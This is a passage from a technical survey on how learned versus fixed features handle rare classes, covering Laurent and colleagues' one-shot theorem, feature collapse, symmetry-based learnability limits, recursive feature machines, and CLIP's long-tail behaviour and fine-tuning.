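Laurent and colleagues next derive a success rate from the kernel. They first consider a simpler problem, with one training sentence from the same sequence as the test sentence and t distractors, each from an unrelated sequence. The kernel succeeds if it gives the test sentence a higher similarity to the training sentence from its own sequence than to any distractor.

List all N possible sentences from least to most likely to be the counterpart, and let p_i be the probability of the sentence at place i, counting from zero. A random distractor ranks below that sentence with probability i/N, and all t distractors do so with probability (i/N)^t. The success rate is therefore

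H_t(p) = Σᵢ (i/N)^t × p_i

Laurent and colleagues call this the permuted moment. Unlike entropy, it is large when the probability is concentrated on a few sentences and small when it is spread across many. They proved that no fixed similarity measure can exceed the permuted moment of K*, averaged over test sentences, and that K* reaches this limit once tiny adjustments break its ties.

The main theorem uses 1,999 distractors, one for each of the other sequences in the task. Suppose that someone can narrow the counterpart down to a certain fraction of all sentences, but has no reason to prefer any sentence within that fraction. The permuted moment then gives these success rates:

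| Fraction of sentences that could be the counterpart | Success against 1,999 distractors |
|---|---|
| All of them | 0.05% |
| 1 in 100 | 5% |
| 1 in 2,000 | 63% |
| 1 in 1,953,125 | 99.95% |

The last row describes someone who knows the partition, since only one of the 1,953,125 concept sequences fits the test sentence. The best fixed kernel is much closer to the first row.

If no sentence is more than m times as likely as a random one to be the counterpart, the success rate is at most m/(t + 1). For sentences that share no more than two words with the test sentence, m is about 21, which gives 21/2,000, or about 1%. The true counterpart shares three or more words about 0.3% of the time, and the proof counts all of those cases as successes. Repeated links and a simplification in the counting bring the total bound to about 1.5%.

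The theorem for any vocabulary size, sentence length and number of classes R has the same structure:

average error ≥ Σ f(k) × g(k) − (1/R) × (1 + ½ × max f(k))

Here the pattern k records how many groups of each size the links between two sentences produce. A sentence with pattern k is f(k) times as likely as a random sentence to be the counterpart, as in the table above. g(k) is a lower bound on the share of sentence pairs with that pattern, which Laurent and colleagues get from Cayley's formula for the number of ways to join labelled points into a tree. The sum and the maximum cover only patterns with at least a chosen number of independent links. In the main setting that number is seven of a possible nine, which roughly means sentences with no more than two words in common.

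The remaining 1/R, or 1/1000, is the most that luck can add to the chance of success. The label can be right by luck when the most similar training sentence is a familiar one from the correct class. Familiar sentences from that class come from a sequence unrelated to the test sentence's, so they are no more likely to be the most similar than familiar sentences from any other class. When a class has several unfamiliar sentences, the proof adds up the chance of success for each, so the limit grows in proportion to n*.

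### One-hot features worked out by hand

The simplest fixed features are one-hot encodings of the words, joined end to end. The inner product of two sentences is then the number of positions where their words match. The success rate is easy to estimate when there is one unfamiliar sentence per class.

The test sentence and its true counterpart have the same concept at each position, and each concept has 30 words, so they have the same word at a given position with probability 1/30. Over nine positions, they match 0.3 times on average. An unrelated sentence matches at a given position with probability 1/150, or 0.06 times on average over the nine. Any one unrelated sentence is therefore unlikely to match the test sentence better than the counterpart does, but of the 5,999 other training sentences, about nine match it at two or more positions.

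In the table, ties are broken at random, and the counterpart "wins" if the rule selects it.

| Matching words | Chance for the counterpart | Expected number of other sentences | Chance that the counterpart wins | Contribution to success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73.7% | 5,649 | almost 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 22.9% | 341 | almost 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 3.2% | 9.2 | 9% | 0.30% |
| 3 | 0.25% | 0.14 | 93% | 0.24% |
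| 4 or more | 0.01% | 0.001 | almost 100% | 0.01% |

In the row for two matches, the counterpart loses if any other sentence has three or more matches, which happens about 13% of the time. Otherwise, it ties with about nine others and wins roughly one time in nine.

The contributions add up to 0.55%. Chance adds about 0.08%, since five of the other 5,999 sentences are familiar ones with the right label. The total of about 0.6% agrees with what Laurent and colleagues measured. The same calculation for a 50-word vocabulary, where concepts have only ten words and matches are more common, gives 2.0%, which also agrees with their experiment.

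This calculation also shows why the theorem's limit of 1.6% is higher than any observed success rate. The proof uses one training sentence from each sequence, 2,000 in all, and leaves out the other 4,000. With only 1,999 competing sentences, the hand calculation gives a success rate of about 1.2% before allowing for chance.

### Experiments with learned and fixed features

Laurent and colleagues then trained a network on the same tasks. The same small network turns the word at each of the nine positions, represented as a one-hot vector, into ten numbers. A normalisation step, LayerNorm, rescales these ten numbers to have mean 0 and a fixed spread. The resulting 90 numbers go into a second network that scores the 1,000 classes. For each setting, they generated 104 tasks, trained a new network on each until it fitted the training set almost perfectly, and tested it on 10,000 new unfamiliar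 sentences.

They compared it with several nearest-neighbour classifiers and support-vector machines (SVMs) on fixed features. SVMs are linear classifiers that leave the widest possible margin between classes. One SVM used the Gaussian kernel, a standard similarity measure that falls with distance. The table gives the percentage of unfamiliar test sentences that each method classified correctly.

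| Method | n* = 1 | n* = 2 | n* = 3 | n* = 4 | n* = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 99.8 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 100 |
| Nearest neighbour, features learned by the network | 99.9 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 99.9 |
| Nearest neighbour, best fixed kernel | 0.7 | 1.1 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 2.2 |
| Nearest neighbour, one-hot features | 0.6 | 1.1 | 1.4 | 1.7 | 2.1 |
| *Theoretical limit for nearest neighbour on fixed features* | *1.6* | *3.1* | *4.6* | *6.1* | *7.6* |
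| SVM, best fixed kernel | 0.6 | 1.5 | 2.2 | 3.2 | 4.2 |
| SVM, one-hot features | 0.5 | 1.1 | 1.9 | 2.8 | 3.8 |
| SVM, Gaussian kernel | 0.6 | 1.1 | 2.0 | 2.8 | 3.6 |

When tasks are random, about 0.1% of unfamiliar sequences also belong to another class, so the network has hardly any room for improvement. The nearest-neighbour rule with the network's features does as well as the network's own classifier. The same rule with the best fixed kernel gets between 0.7% and 2.2%, so the difference comes from the features.

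The theorem covers only the nearest-neighbour rule, so the SVM experiments test whether fixed features would work with a better classifier. With several unfamiliar sentences per class, the SVMs did somewhat better than nearest neighbour, probably because a linear classifier can combine evidence from all the sentences. But even with five per class, no SVM exceeded 4.2% accuracy. Tuning made little difference. The best fixed kernel needs rescaling before an SVM can use it, and in one test with 50 words and three unfamiliar sentences per class, accuracy stayed between 5.0% and 7.6% as the scaling constant varied by a factor of a million.

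Tasks with a 50-word vocabulary are easier for fixed features. With the best fixed kernel, the nearest-neighbour rule's success rate rose from 2.4% with one unfamiliar sentence to 8.0% with five, and the corresponding SVM reached 15.1%. The theoretical limit for n* unfamiliar sentences is 0.073 × n* + 1/1000, or 36.6% for five. The network again got at least 99.9% right.

In the last column of the table, familiar and unfamiliar sequences both have five training sentences, so the two kinds are interchangeable. Fixed features would therefore also get only about 2% to 4% of new sentences from familiar sequences right, so their failure in this model is not limited to rare sequences.

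### How training reveals the concepts

The familiar sentences contain plenty of evidence about which words belong together, because the five in each class have the same concept at each position. If "butter", "cream" and "cheese" appear first in different sentences of one class, this suggests that they represent the same concept.

In a training set of 6,000 sentences from 1,000 classes, a typical pair of different words from the same concept appears at the same position in two sentences of the same class about 44 times. For a pair from different concepts, this happens about 4 times, and only because each class also has one sentence from its unfamiliar sequence. These counts are far enough apart to recover the partition almost perfectly, and no single class has to supply much of the evidence.

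A linear classifier on one-hot features cannot pool this evidence. It has 1,350 weights per class, one for each combination of position and word, so nothing it learns about "cheese" carries over to "butter", no matter how often the two words are interchangeable in other classes.

The network can pool information about a word across classes and positions because it represents the word with the same ten numbers wherever it appears. Training gives similar numbers to words that are interchangeable in the familiar sentences. If all words in a concept end up with the same numbers, the test sentence and its training counterpart become identical inputs to the second part of the network, so a network that labels one correctly must also label the other correctly.

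In *Feature Collapse*, Laurent, von Brecht and Bresson (2023) examined the word features that such networks learn. They used three concepts of 400 words each, 15-word sentences, and 1,000 classes with five training sentences per class. All words within a concept were equally common, and every class had a single sequence of concepts, so no sentences were unfamiliar. The network was even simpler than before, with a vector of 100 numbers for each word and a linear classifier on top. It classified all test sentences correctly.

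The 1,200 word vectors had collapsed into three tight clusters, one per concept, at the corners of an equilateral triangle. The vectors' average length was 1.41 (standard deviation 0.13), compared with the theoretical prediction of 1.42. Laurent and colleagues proved that with unlimited training data and certain symmetries in the task, words with the same role receive exactly the same vector. The prediction held up well in the experiment even though each word appeared only about 60 times.

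In feature collapse, the features of input parts that play the same role converge, even when the parts come from different classes. Two patches of grass would get the same features whether the picture shows a cow or a horse. A rare class can benefit because the model has already learned from common classes which parts are interchangeable. Feature collapse differs from neural collapse, in which all the training examples of a class converge to one point in the last layer.

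### Why the network does not contradict the theorem

Under the theorem, no feature map chosen before the task is randomly drawn can succeed on more than 1.6% of unfamiliar sentences. The nearest-neighbour rule succeeds on 99.9% of them with the network's features. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the network learns its features from the training set, which depends on the task.

The network's features are fixed once training ends. If they were reused on a new task drawn at random, with a new partition of the vocabulary, the theorem would apply and they would fail as other fixed features do. For example, a network that had learned to treat butter and cheese as equivalent would still do so in a task that grouped butter with beef.

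Someone still has to choose the network's design in advance. The design here assumes that a sentence consists of separate words and that a word means the same thing at every position. Both assumptions hold for every task in the family, so one design works for all of them. Laurent and colleagues say that choosing a good architecture requires knowing only the family of tasks, whereas choosing good features requires knowing the specific task.

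### Shared concepts and Feldman's unrelated subpopulations

Feldman also studied rare cases with a single training example, but his model leaves out the shared structure that makes transfer possible here. He left it out to separate the effect of memorisation from the effects of how subpopulations relate to each other.

In the model of Laurent and colleagues, each unfamiliar sequence is also a subpopulation, but all sequences use the same five concepts. A learner can therefore learn from familiar sentences which words are interchangeable, and apply this to a sequence it has seen only once. In this way, the learner can acquire Feldman's coupling condition, which describes how far a prediction on one example carries over to others of its kind. A correct label on the unfamiliar training sentence carries over to a new sentence from the same sequence less than 1% of the time with one-hot features,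 but almost always with learned features.

Feldman noted that the representation behind this coupling might come from domain knowledge or from the data. The theorem rules out domain knowledge as the source for a learner with no knowledge of how the words group together.

Learned features do not remove the need for memorisation in this model. The task assigns sequences to classes at random, so the familiar sentences give no information about which class an unfamiliar sequence belongs to. A network trained without the one unfamiliar sentence of a class would label that sentence correctly about one time in 1,000. With the sentence in the training set, it is right nearly every time, so the memorisation score is close to 1. The network also needs the right features to apply the memorised label to the next unfamiliar sentence of that class.

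The same reasoning limits what features can do. If a test sentence comes from a sequence with no training sentences, a network that has learned all five concepts perfectly may still be unable to do better than guess among the 1,000 classes. Feldman's optimal learner faces the same limit.

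## What the proof depends on, and the effect of word frequency

The 2022 theorem limits fixed features to a success rate of at most 1.6% on unfamiliar sentences, but it averages over all possible tasks and covers only the nearest-neighbour rule. The network that exceeded this limit had some knowledge of the task built into its design. Certain sequences of concepts were rare in the data, but the words were all equally common, which is never true of real text.

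### Prior knowledge of the task

The average over all tasks includes groupings of the words that make no sense to anyone. But a cook could sort most food words into dairy, vegetables and meat without reading any training sentences.

But this knowledge has to be fairly complete. Suppose a designer knows the right concept for some of the 150 words, spread evenly over the five concepts, and compares a new sentence with each training sentence only at positions where both words are known. The designer rules out any training sentence that disagrees at one of these positions, then chooses the remaining one with the most agreements. With 6,000 training sentences, a rough calculation gives a success rate of about 10% if the designer knows half of the words and about 75% if the designer knows four fifths.

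For ordinary kernels, the limit applies to each grouping as well as to the average. One-hot features, the Gaussian kernel and the best fixed kernel K* all give the same similarities when two words, such as "butter" and "beef", are swapped throughout the data. A method that uses only these similarities does equally well on every grouping, so its success rate on each one equals its average. To beat the limit on one particular grouping, a fixed kernel has to treat particular words differently, and whoever chooses the kernel has to know which words.

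The limit also depends on vocabulary size and sentence length. *A Model of One-Shot Generalization* (Laurent, von Brecht and Bresson, 2022), an earlier version of the same work, tested an easier setting with a 30-word vocabulary and 15-word sentences. Half of the 10,000 training sentences came from sequences that occurred only once. With the best fixed kernel, the nearest-neighbour rule got 15.8% of new unfamiliar sentences right and an SVM got 16.8%. An SVM with the Gaussian kernel got 7.4% right, and the network got 99.97%.

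Each concept had only six words in this setting, so a test sentence matched its training counterpart at 2.5 of the 15 word positions on average, compared with 0.5 for an unrelated sentence. Fixed features do better on rare cases when the cases share more surface detail.

### Other classifiers on fixed features

The SVM experiments suggest that a stronger classifier would not do much better with fixed features than the nearest-neighbour rule, but Laurent and colleagues have no proof for SVMs or for the network's success, only experiments.

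The theorem rules out only methods that compare whole sentences using a similarity measure that training cannot change. No theorem of this kind could rule out every classifier on fixed features, because the successful network takes one-hot vectors as its input and could itself be called such a classifier.

An SVM is still limited in this way. It scores a class with a weighted sum of similarities,

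score(x) = Σᵢ αᵢ K(x, xᵢ)

where the xᵢ are the training sentences. Training sets the weights αᵢ but leaves K alone. With plain one-hot features, K(x, xᵢ) is zero when two sentences have no word in common at any position, as is usual for a test sentence and its counterpart. The one training sentence that could identify the class then adds nothing to the score, whatever its weight.

### What the network's design contributes

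The network uses the same encoder at all nine positions to turn each word into ten numbers. This encoder holds only about 80,000 of the network's 2.3 million weights, but sharing it builds in the assumption that a word means the same thing wherever it appears. A standard fully connected network, in which every first-layer unit receives all 1,350 input coordinates, lacks this assumption, so "butter" in position 1 would be as unrelated to "butter" in position 2 as to "beef".

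Li, Zhang and Arora (2020), in *Why Are Convolutional Nets More Sample-Efficient than Fully-Connected Nets?*, worked out how many extra training examples a learner can need when such information is missing. Their analysis uses equivariant learners. A learner is equivariant under a transformation if applying that transformation to every training and test input leaves its predictions unchanged.

Fully connected networks trained by ordinary gradient descent are equivariant under rotations of the input space. Rotating all the inputs and the first layer's weights in the same way leaves the outputs unchanged. Random Gaussian weights are as likely to start in the rotated position as in the original one, and each training step keeps the rotated and original weights matched. Adam, a widely used variant of gradient descent, breaks this symmetry but is still equivariant under reorderings of the input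 coordinates.

An equivariant learner learns every rotated or reordered version of a task as well as it learns the original. It therefore needs enough data to tell all these versions apart, even if only one of them occurs.

In the simplest example, each input has d coordinates, one of which is +1 or −1 and the rest 0, much like a one-hot vector. The label is the sign of the nonzero coordinate, so the sum of the coordinates always equals the label. But a rotation-equivariant learner's prediction depends on a test input only through its inner products with the training inputs. If the test input's nonzero coordinate was always 0 in training, these inner products are all 0 for both signs, so the learner is right half the time. With 1,000 coordinates and fewer than 500 training examples, its error is at least 25%. The network can change its features during training, but this does not help with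 a coordinate that was always 0 in the training data.

Li and colleagues also give an example with reordering, in which the learner must tell whether two white pixels in a ring of d pixels are adjacent or separated by one black pixel. Any learner that is equivariant under reordering needs at least d/10 examples (100 for 1,000 pixels) to bring its average error down to 25%, because it has no information about which pixels are neighbours. A small convolutional network, which applies the same filter at every place in the image, needs only nine examples. With those nine, the network that best fits the training data has at least a 99% probability of classifying every new image correctly, however many pixels there are.

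In another of their tasks, the gap is between a number of examples that grows with d² and one that does not grow with d.

For the food words, these symmetries mean that a fully connected network would do just as well if someone shuffled the vocabulary separately at each position. It would therefore have to learn nine separate groupings, each from the evidence at one position. At a single position, two words from the same concept appear in sentences of the same class about 5 times, and two words from different concepts about 0.5 times, compared with 44 and 4 times over all nine positions. The single-position counts are probably still enough to recover the groups, because each word has 29 others in its concept to compare with. So the shared encoder should make learning easier, but the symmetry argument does not show that the network needs it, and Laurent and colleagues did not train a network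 without a shared encoder.

Giving the fixed features the same information would not be enough, because the best fixed kernel, K*, already uses it. K* averages over groupings that apply to all nine positions alike, and it still got only 0.7% of unfamiliar sentences right. The information that all positions share one grouping is of little use until the learner identifies that grouping.

Symmetry can also make a task too slow to learn, whatever the amount of data. Abbe and Boix-Adserà (2022), in *On the non-universality of deep learning*, measure this for a target function f and a group of transformations g by the quantity

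max over h of the average over g of (correlation of f(g(x)) with h(x))²

where h is any function of fixed size. If the value is tiny, no single function resembles more than a few of the transformed targets, and an equivariant network trained by noisy gradient descent cannot learn f efficiently. Yehudai and Shamir made a similar argument against fixed features, using waves in random directions. Here it applies to networks that learn their features.

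One of Abbe and Boix-Adserà's hard targets is the sum of d inputs, each +1 or −1, modulo 8. Under a standard assumption from cryptography, a fully connected network with Gaussian starting weights cannot learn this target from noisy examples in a reasonable time. A network designed to add modulo 8 could compute it without training. For inputs of this kind, they also characterised which targets a fully connected network can learn to predict even slightly better than a constant guess. The target has to correlate noticeably with a product of only a few of the inputs, or of all but a few, and making the network deeper than two layers does not let it learn any others.

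### Learning features without a neural network

The theorem places no condition on how a learner adjusts its features to the data, and for the food words simple counting would be enough. A learner could count how often each pair of words occurs at the same position in two sentences of the same class. The count would be about 44 for the 2,200 or so pairs from the same concept and about 4 for the 9,000 other pairs, so a cut-off of 20 would separate nearly all of the same-concept pairs from the rest. The learner could then replace each word with its group and apply the nearest-neighbour rule.

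This procedure learns features without a network or gradients. It works because whoever wrote it knew that words fall into groups and that sentences of one class tend to follow the same sequence. The network in the 2022 experiments had less specific guidance.

Radhakrishnan, Beaglehole and colleagues (2022), in *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines*, developed a more general method, the recursive feature machine. It is a kernel method that learns its own measure of distance. The kernel is

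K_M(x, z) = exp(−γ × ‖x − z‖_M), with ‖x − z‖_M² = (x − z)ᵀ M (x − z)

where γ is a positive constant and M is a table of numbers with one row and one column per input coordinate. At the start, M is the identity matrix, which gives ordinary distance. The algorithm then repeats three steps:

1. Fit a predictor f to the training data by kernel regression with K_M.
2. At each training example, compute the gradient ∇f, which measures how strongly the prediction reacts to each input coordinate.
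3. Replace M with the average of ∇f ∇fᵀ over the training examples.

Suppose the prediction rises by 2 for each unit of the first coordinate and by 0.1 for each unit of the second. Under the new M, a difference of one unit in the first coordinate counts as a distance of 2, and the same difference in the second counts as 0.1. The next predictor therefore treats examples as similar if they agree on the first coordinate, even if they differ on the second.

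M can also make two coordinates interchangeable. Replacing "butter" with "cheese" in a one-hot sentence lowers one coordinate by 1 and raises another by 1. If both coordinates affect the predictor's output equally, the two changes cancel and the distance between the sentences becomes 0.

The update is closely related to counting words by class. A simple linear predictor can score a class by adding up how often each word of the sentence appeared at the same position in that class's training sentences. The gradient of that score is the list of these counts, and the update sums the products of counts over the classes. The entry of M for "butter" and "cheese" in position 1 is then proportional to the number of same-class sentence pairs in which one sentence has "butter" in that position and the other has "cheese". The recursive feature machine starts from a different predictor, so this does not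 show that it would solve the 2022 tasks.

Radhakrishnan and colleagues tested the method mainly on tables of data. These are average accuracies over 121 classification datasets:

| Method | Features | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Recursive feature machine | learned | 85.4 |
| Laplace kernel | fixed | 83.8 |
| Neural tangent kernel | fixed | 82.7 |
| Random forest (an ensemble of decision trees) | not a kernel method | 82.0 |
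| SVM with Gaussian kernel | fixed | 81.8 |
| Neural network | learned | 79.4 |

The Laplace kernel is the same method with M left at its starting value, so learning M added 1.6 points on average. Learning M generally helped more on the larger datasets. All the fixed kernels in the table outperformed the neural network, which suggests that the original columns of tabular datasets like these are often decent features already.

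In one experiment, learning the distance greatly improved performance on an imbalanced task. Radhakrishnan and colleagues used a training set of 500 pictures of aeroplanes and 53 of trucks, and added a small star to the corner of each picture, white for one class and black for the other. The kernel fitted the training set perfectly from the start, but at first it scored only 55.8% on a balanced test set. After several updates, M's weight was concentrated on the star and the test score reached 100%.

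The star is a shortcut. The method gives weight to whatever changes the prediction most, whether or not it has anything to do with trucks. Radhakrishnan and colleagues think neural networks do the same, and propose that in each layer, with weights W, WᵀW is proportional to the average of ∇f ∇fᵀ, where the gradients are taken with respect to the layer's input. They proved this for some simplified kinds of training. In networks trained normally on the 121 datasets, the median correlation between the two matrices was above 0.85. They used the relation to examine a network trained to detect lipstick in photographs of faces, and found that it relied on the eyes. Replacing the eyes in the test photographs lowered its accuracy by 27.2 points, compared with 3.7 points for replacing the lips.

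So features do not have to come from a neural network. However, a recursive feature machine learns only a linear transformation of its inputs, which corresponds to the first layer of a network. Radhakrishnan and colleagues leave open when deeper features are worth having.

### When some words are rare

In *Feature Collapse* (2023), Laurent and colleagues repeated their experiment on three concepts of 400 words each, this time with long-tailed word frequencies. They kept the 1,000 classes, the 15-word sentences and the simple network, which consists of word vectors and a linear classifier. Within each concept, the frequency of the word at rank r was proportional to 1/r. In a training set with five sentences per class, the most common vegetable word occurs about 3,800 times and the rarest about ten times.

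They trained the network with and without LayerNorm, the step that rescales each word's vector. The table gives accuracy on new sentences.

| Word frequencies | Training sentences per class | Without LayerNorm (%) | With LayerNorm (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 5 | 100 | 100 |
| Zipf | 5 | 45 | 100 |
| Zipf | 500 | 100 | 100 |

The network that scored 45% had still learned which words belong together. Vectors for words of the same concept pointed in much the same direction, but those of common words were long and those of rare words were short. The damage occurred in the linear classifier, which has a separate weight vector for each class and position. The score of class k is

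u_k,1 · w(word 1) + u_k,2 · w(word 2) + … + u_k,15 · w(word 15)

where w is the vector of a word and u_k,ℓ is the classifier's vector for position ℓ.

Suppose a class has a vegetable in both its first and its third position. With only five training sentences, the first position may happen to contain common vegetables such as potato and lettuce, while the third contains rare ones such as achojcha. Each training sentence changes the weight vector u_k,ℓ in proportion to the vector of the word at position ℓ. If the common words have vectors of length 2 and the rare words have vectors of length 0.5, the same training errors move u_k,1 four times as far as u_k,3. The two weight vectors should be identical because they represent the same concept, but the classifier relies heavily on the first position and makes little use of the third.

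With 500 sentences per class, every position has a similar mix of common and rare words, so the weight vectors are nearly equal and accuracy returns to 100%, although rare words still have shorter vectors. The problem also requires a long tail, because if a few very common words made up nearly all the data, the rare ones would cause only small disturbances.

LayerNorm removes the differences in length directly by giving every vector of 100 numbers a length of √100 = 10, so achojcha counts as much as potato. Image networks had a similar bias, with longer weight vectors for common classes, which Kang and colleagues corrected by dividing out the length after training.

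### The theorems on word vectors

Besides their theorem for equally common words, Laurent and colleagues proved two results for unequal frequencies. One is that, with LayerNorm, the loss is still lowest when all words of a concept have the same vector and the vectors of different concepts are spread at equal angles, as long as every word has some chance of occurring.

The other theorem covers the network without LayerNorm. It considers arrangements in which words of a concept share a direction but may differ in length. Let r be the length of a word's vector, μ the word's frequency within its concept, c the length of the classifier's vectors, L the number of words per sentence, n the number of concepts and λ the strength of weight decay. Training can come to rest at such an arrangement only if every word satisfies

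(λ/L) × (r/c) × (n − 1 + exp(n × c × r / (n − 1))) = μ

The left-hand side increases with r, so more frequent words must have longer vectors. For very short vectors, the exponential is close to 1 and length is roughly proportional to frequency. For long vectors, the exponential dominates and length grows only with the logarithm of frequency. With three concepts, for example, a word with c × r = 3 is about 410 times as frequent as a word with c × r = 0.2, but its vector is only 15 times as long.

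All three theorems assume unlimited training data, so they do not cover the run that scored 45%. The explanation of that failure relies on the pattern of weights that Laurent and colleagues observed. The theorems also assume that no sequence of concepts plays a special role among the classes. This holds exactly when every possible sequence is a class. With three concepts and 15 positions, that would take 14.3 million classes, but the experiments used 1,000. For unequal frequencies without LayerNorm, Laurent and colleagues proved only that training can stop at the arrangement described. They conjecture that no other arrangement has a lower loss.

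LayerNorm helps here because even the rarest words occurred often enough for the network to learn their direction. If a word never appeared in training, LayerNorm also rescales its random starting vector to length 10, so the classifier gives a meaningless direction as much weight as a learned one.

Language modelling is much less regular than this setting. Wu and Papyan (2024), in *Linguistic Collapse*, point out that the work on feature collapse covers only shallow models and rather rigid text. They trained small language models, with 3.4 million to 205 million weights, on simple stories. Predicting the next token (a word or part of a word) is a classification task, here with 29,233 classes of very unequal size. The average token had about 16,000 training examples, with a standard deviation of over 32,000. The widest models had 1,024 feature coordinates, far too few to place all the classes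 at equal angles.

Wu and Papyan looked for neural collapse in the features from which the model predicts the next token, so their results do not concern input word vectors. With larger models and longer training, the features of contexts followed by the same token moved closer together relative to the distance between the averages for different tokens, and those averages spread more evenly in all directions. Both changes correlated with better predictions on new text, even among models that differed only in their random seed. The measurements weight every pair of tokens equally, however common the tokens are, so the changes are unlikely to be confined to the few most common tokens.

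## Rare classes and facts in large pretrained models, 2022–2026

The 2022 theorem covers features chosen without knowing which of a task's words belong together. Features from a large pretrained model only partly fit this description, because they are fixed before the new task is known but come from data that probably contained many of the same objects and words. A company or research group trains the model on hundreds of millions of captioned images, or on much of the public web, and others use its features for their own tasks, often without changing them. The pretraining data are also long-tailed, so the features may be poor for whatever was rare on the web.

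### Concept frequency and zero-shot accuracy

Much of the research on images concerns CLIP, a type of model that OpenAI introduced in 2021. It has two networks, one that turns an image into a vector and one that turns a text into a vector of the same length. Training on batches of captioned web images moves each image's vector towards that of its own caption and away from those of the other captions in the batch. To classify an image, a user writes a short text for each class, such as "a photo of a dog", and the model picks the class whose text vector has the highest cosine similarity to the image vector. Researchers call this zero-shot classification because the user supplies no labelled examples.

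Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, asked how new the classes in such tests really are to the model. They collected 4,029 concepts, such as objects, scenes and activities, from 27 test tasks. For each concept, they counted the pretraining examples in which both the caption and the image contained it, using an automatic tagger for the images. Across pretraining datasets of 3 million to 400 million images, average accuracy followed

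accuracy ≈ a + b × log₁₀(frequency)

so each tenfold increase in frequency added about the same number of points, b. Going from 100 to 1,000 images of a concept helped about as much as going from 100,000 to 1,000,000.

Pretraining data is also more likely to contain near-copies of test images for common concepts, which could produce the same trend. Udandarao and colleagues therefore examined models trained on a 200-million-image dataset without the 50 million images most similar to the test sets. Accuracy was much lower, but it still rose with the logarithm of frequency. The trend also held for models trained on 30 million artificial images and captions with a different mix of concepts.

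The "Let It Wag!" test set covers 290 of the rarest concepts, including eggnog, the wormsnake and the tropical kingbird. Forty CLIP models scored up to 20 percentage points lower on it than on ImageNet. Some of this gap may come from the difficulty of the concepts rather than their rarity, since a tropical kingbird, for example, is easily confused with other birds. The gap was smaller for larger models. Among these, each extra point on ImageNet was associated with about 1.6 extra points on the rare concepts.

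If the formula holds, extra images raise accuracy most for concepts that have few. Adding 100 images would raise accuracy by 0.3 × b points for a concept that has 100, but by only about 0.00004 × b points for one that has a million. *Dynamic Cluster Data Sampling for Efficient and Long-Tail-Aware Vision-Language Pre-training* (2026) supports this with a method that shows the network rare concepts more often. A model trained this way outperformed a standard model trained on twice as many samples on rare ImageNet classes, and lost almost no accuracy on common ones. Randomly halving the data, by contrast, lowered accuracy at every frequency. In all these models, accuracy still rose roughly with the logarithm of frequency.

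There is less evidence about commercial models because their training data are secret. *Why Do Vision Language Models Struggle To Recognize Human Emotions?* (2026) uses the frequency of emotion words in a historical text collection in place of those data. On a test set with equally many examples of each emotion, the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen2.5-VL correlated with how common the emotion's name was. The correlation appeared in several languages, but it is based on a short list of words, and emotions with rare names may also be harder to see in a face.

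### Why CLIP withstands imbalance better than supervised training

CLIP models are still less sensitive to frequency than networks trained on class labels. In *What Makes CLIP More Robust to Long-Tailed Pre-Training Data?*, Wen, Zhao and colleagues (2024) found that CLIP's accuracy on an ImageNet class correlated only weakly with the frequency of that class in the pretraining data. How often CLIP predicted a class was almost unrelated to that frequency. These results are compatible with the logarithmic trend found by Udandarao and colleagues, because they averaged over many concepts of similar frequency, and individual concepts can lie far above or below such an average.

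To find the cause, Wen and colleagues trained CLIP and label-trained networks from scratch on about 450,000 ImageNet images with their original web captions. They first replaced the captions with fixed phrases that contained only the class name, which removed nearly all other information. CLIP's predictions were still much less biased towards common classes than those of the label-trained network.

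The main remaining difference was the number of classes that compete at once. In ordinary supervised training, every image lowers the scores of all the wrong classes, so images of common classes keep lowering the score of a rare one. CLIP compares an image only with the captions in its batch. A batch of 1,024 examples contained about 600 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, and a batch from the whole web contains a far smaller share of all concepts.

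Wen and colleagues tested this by giving the label-trained network a random subset of classes to choose from at each training step. Its bias fell to about the level of CLIP with fixed phrases, and subsets of around 100 classes worked well. Subsets reduce the bias because they lower rare classes' scores less often. If each subset contains a random tenth of the classes, for example, a rare class is a wrong option for only a tenth of the other images, while its own images still raise its score every time.

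Richer captions, more data and more concepts outside the test classes each made CLIP more accurate and less sensitive to class frequency. At equal dataset size, web data made the models more biased because it was more imbalanced, although its greater variety within each class partly offset this.

When Wen and colleagues cut some classes to one training image or none, CLIP trained from scratch failed on those classes. It did much better on them with a frozen text encoder from a CLIP model pretrained on far more data. A label-trained network did about as well using fixed class vectors from that text encoder, but only if it also trained on random subsets of classes.

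In the ordinary label-trained network, the weight vectors of the classes without images had collapsed together, much like the minority collapse that Fang and colleagues described. The pretrained text encoder instead supplied well-separated vectors for these classes, because its own training data had included them. The new network could use this information from earlier data because it had learned from other classes how images correspond to text vectors.

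### Fine-tuning for rare classes

Fine-tuning adapts a pretrained model to a new dataset by continuing to train some or all of its weights. Shi, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Long-Tail Learning with Foundation Model*, compared ways of fine-tuning CLIP on two long-tailed benchmarks. The table gives accuracy in percent for head, medium and tail classes. In the last two rows, most of the pretrained weights stay frozen. AdaptFormer adds small trainable modules to the network.

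| Method | ImageNet-LT head | ImageNet-LT medium | ImageNet-LT tail | Places-LT head | Places-LT medium | Places-LT tail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot, no fine-tuning | 69.2 | 67.6 | 67.7 | 38.3 | 39.2 | 45.9 |
| Classifier only | 77.6 | 73.7 | 68.0 | 49.1 | 50.3 | 48.2 |
| All weights | 82.2 | 73.9 | 53.8 | 51.6 | 48.5 | 36.2 |
| Small arbitrary subset of weights | 80.9 | 76.9 | 72.2 | 51.3 | 52.7 | 51.1 |
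| AdaptFormer | 81.3 | 77.4 | 73.4 | 51.7 | 53.1 | 50.9 |

Fine-tuning all the weights lowered accuracy on ImageNet-LT's tail classes by about 14 points, even though the training loss corrected for class frequency. Light fine-tuning raised tail-class accuracy by about 6 points and nearly matched full fine-tuning on head classes.

The first row also shows that these tail classes are not rare for CLIP. Its zero-shot accuracy is nearly the same for all three groups of ImageNet-LT, whose tail classes are rare only because most of their images were removed to create the benchmark. Full fine-tuning therefore damaged features that CLIP already had. A high score on this benchmark is weak evidence that a pretrained model can learn something that was rare in its pretraining data.

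Shi and colleagues explain the damage with the ratio

ζ_j = P_train(x | class j) / P_test(x | class j)

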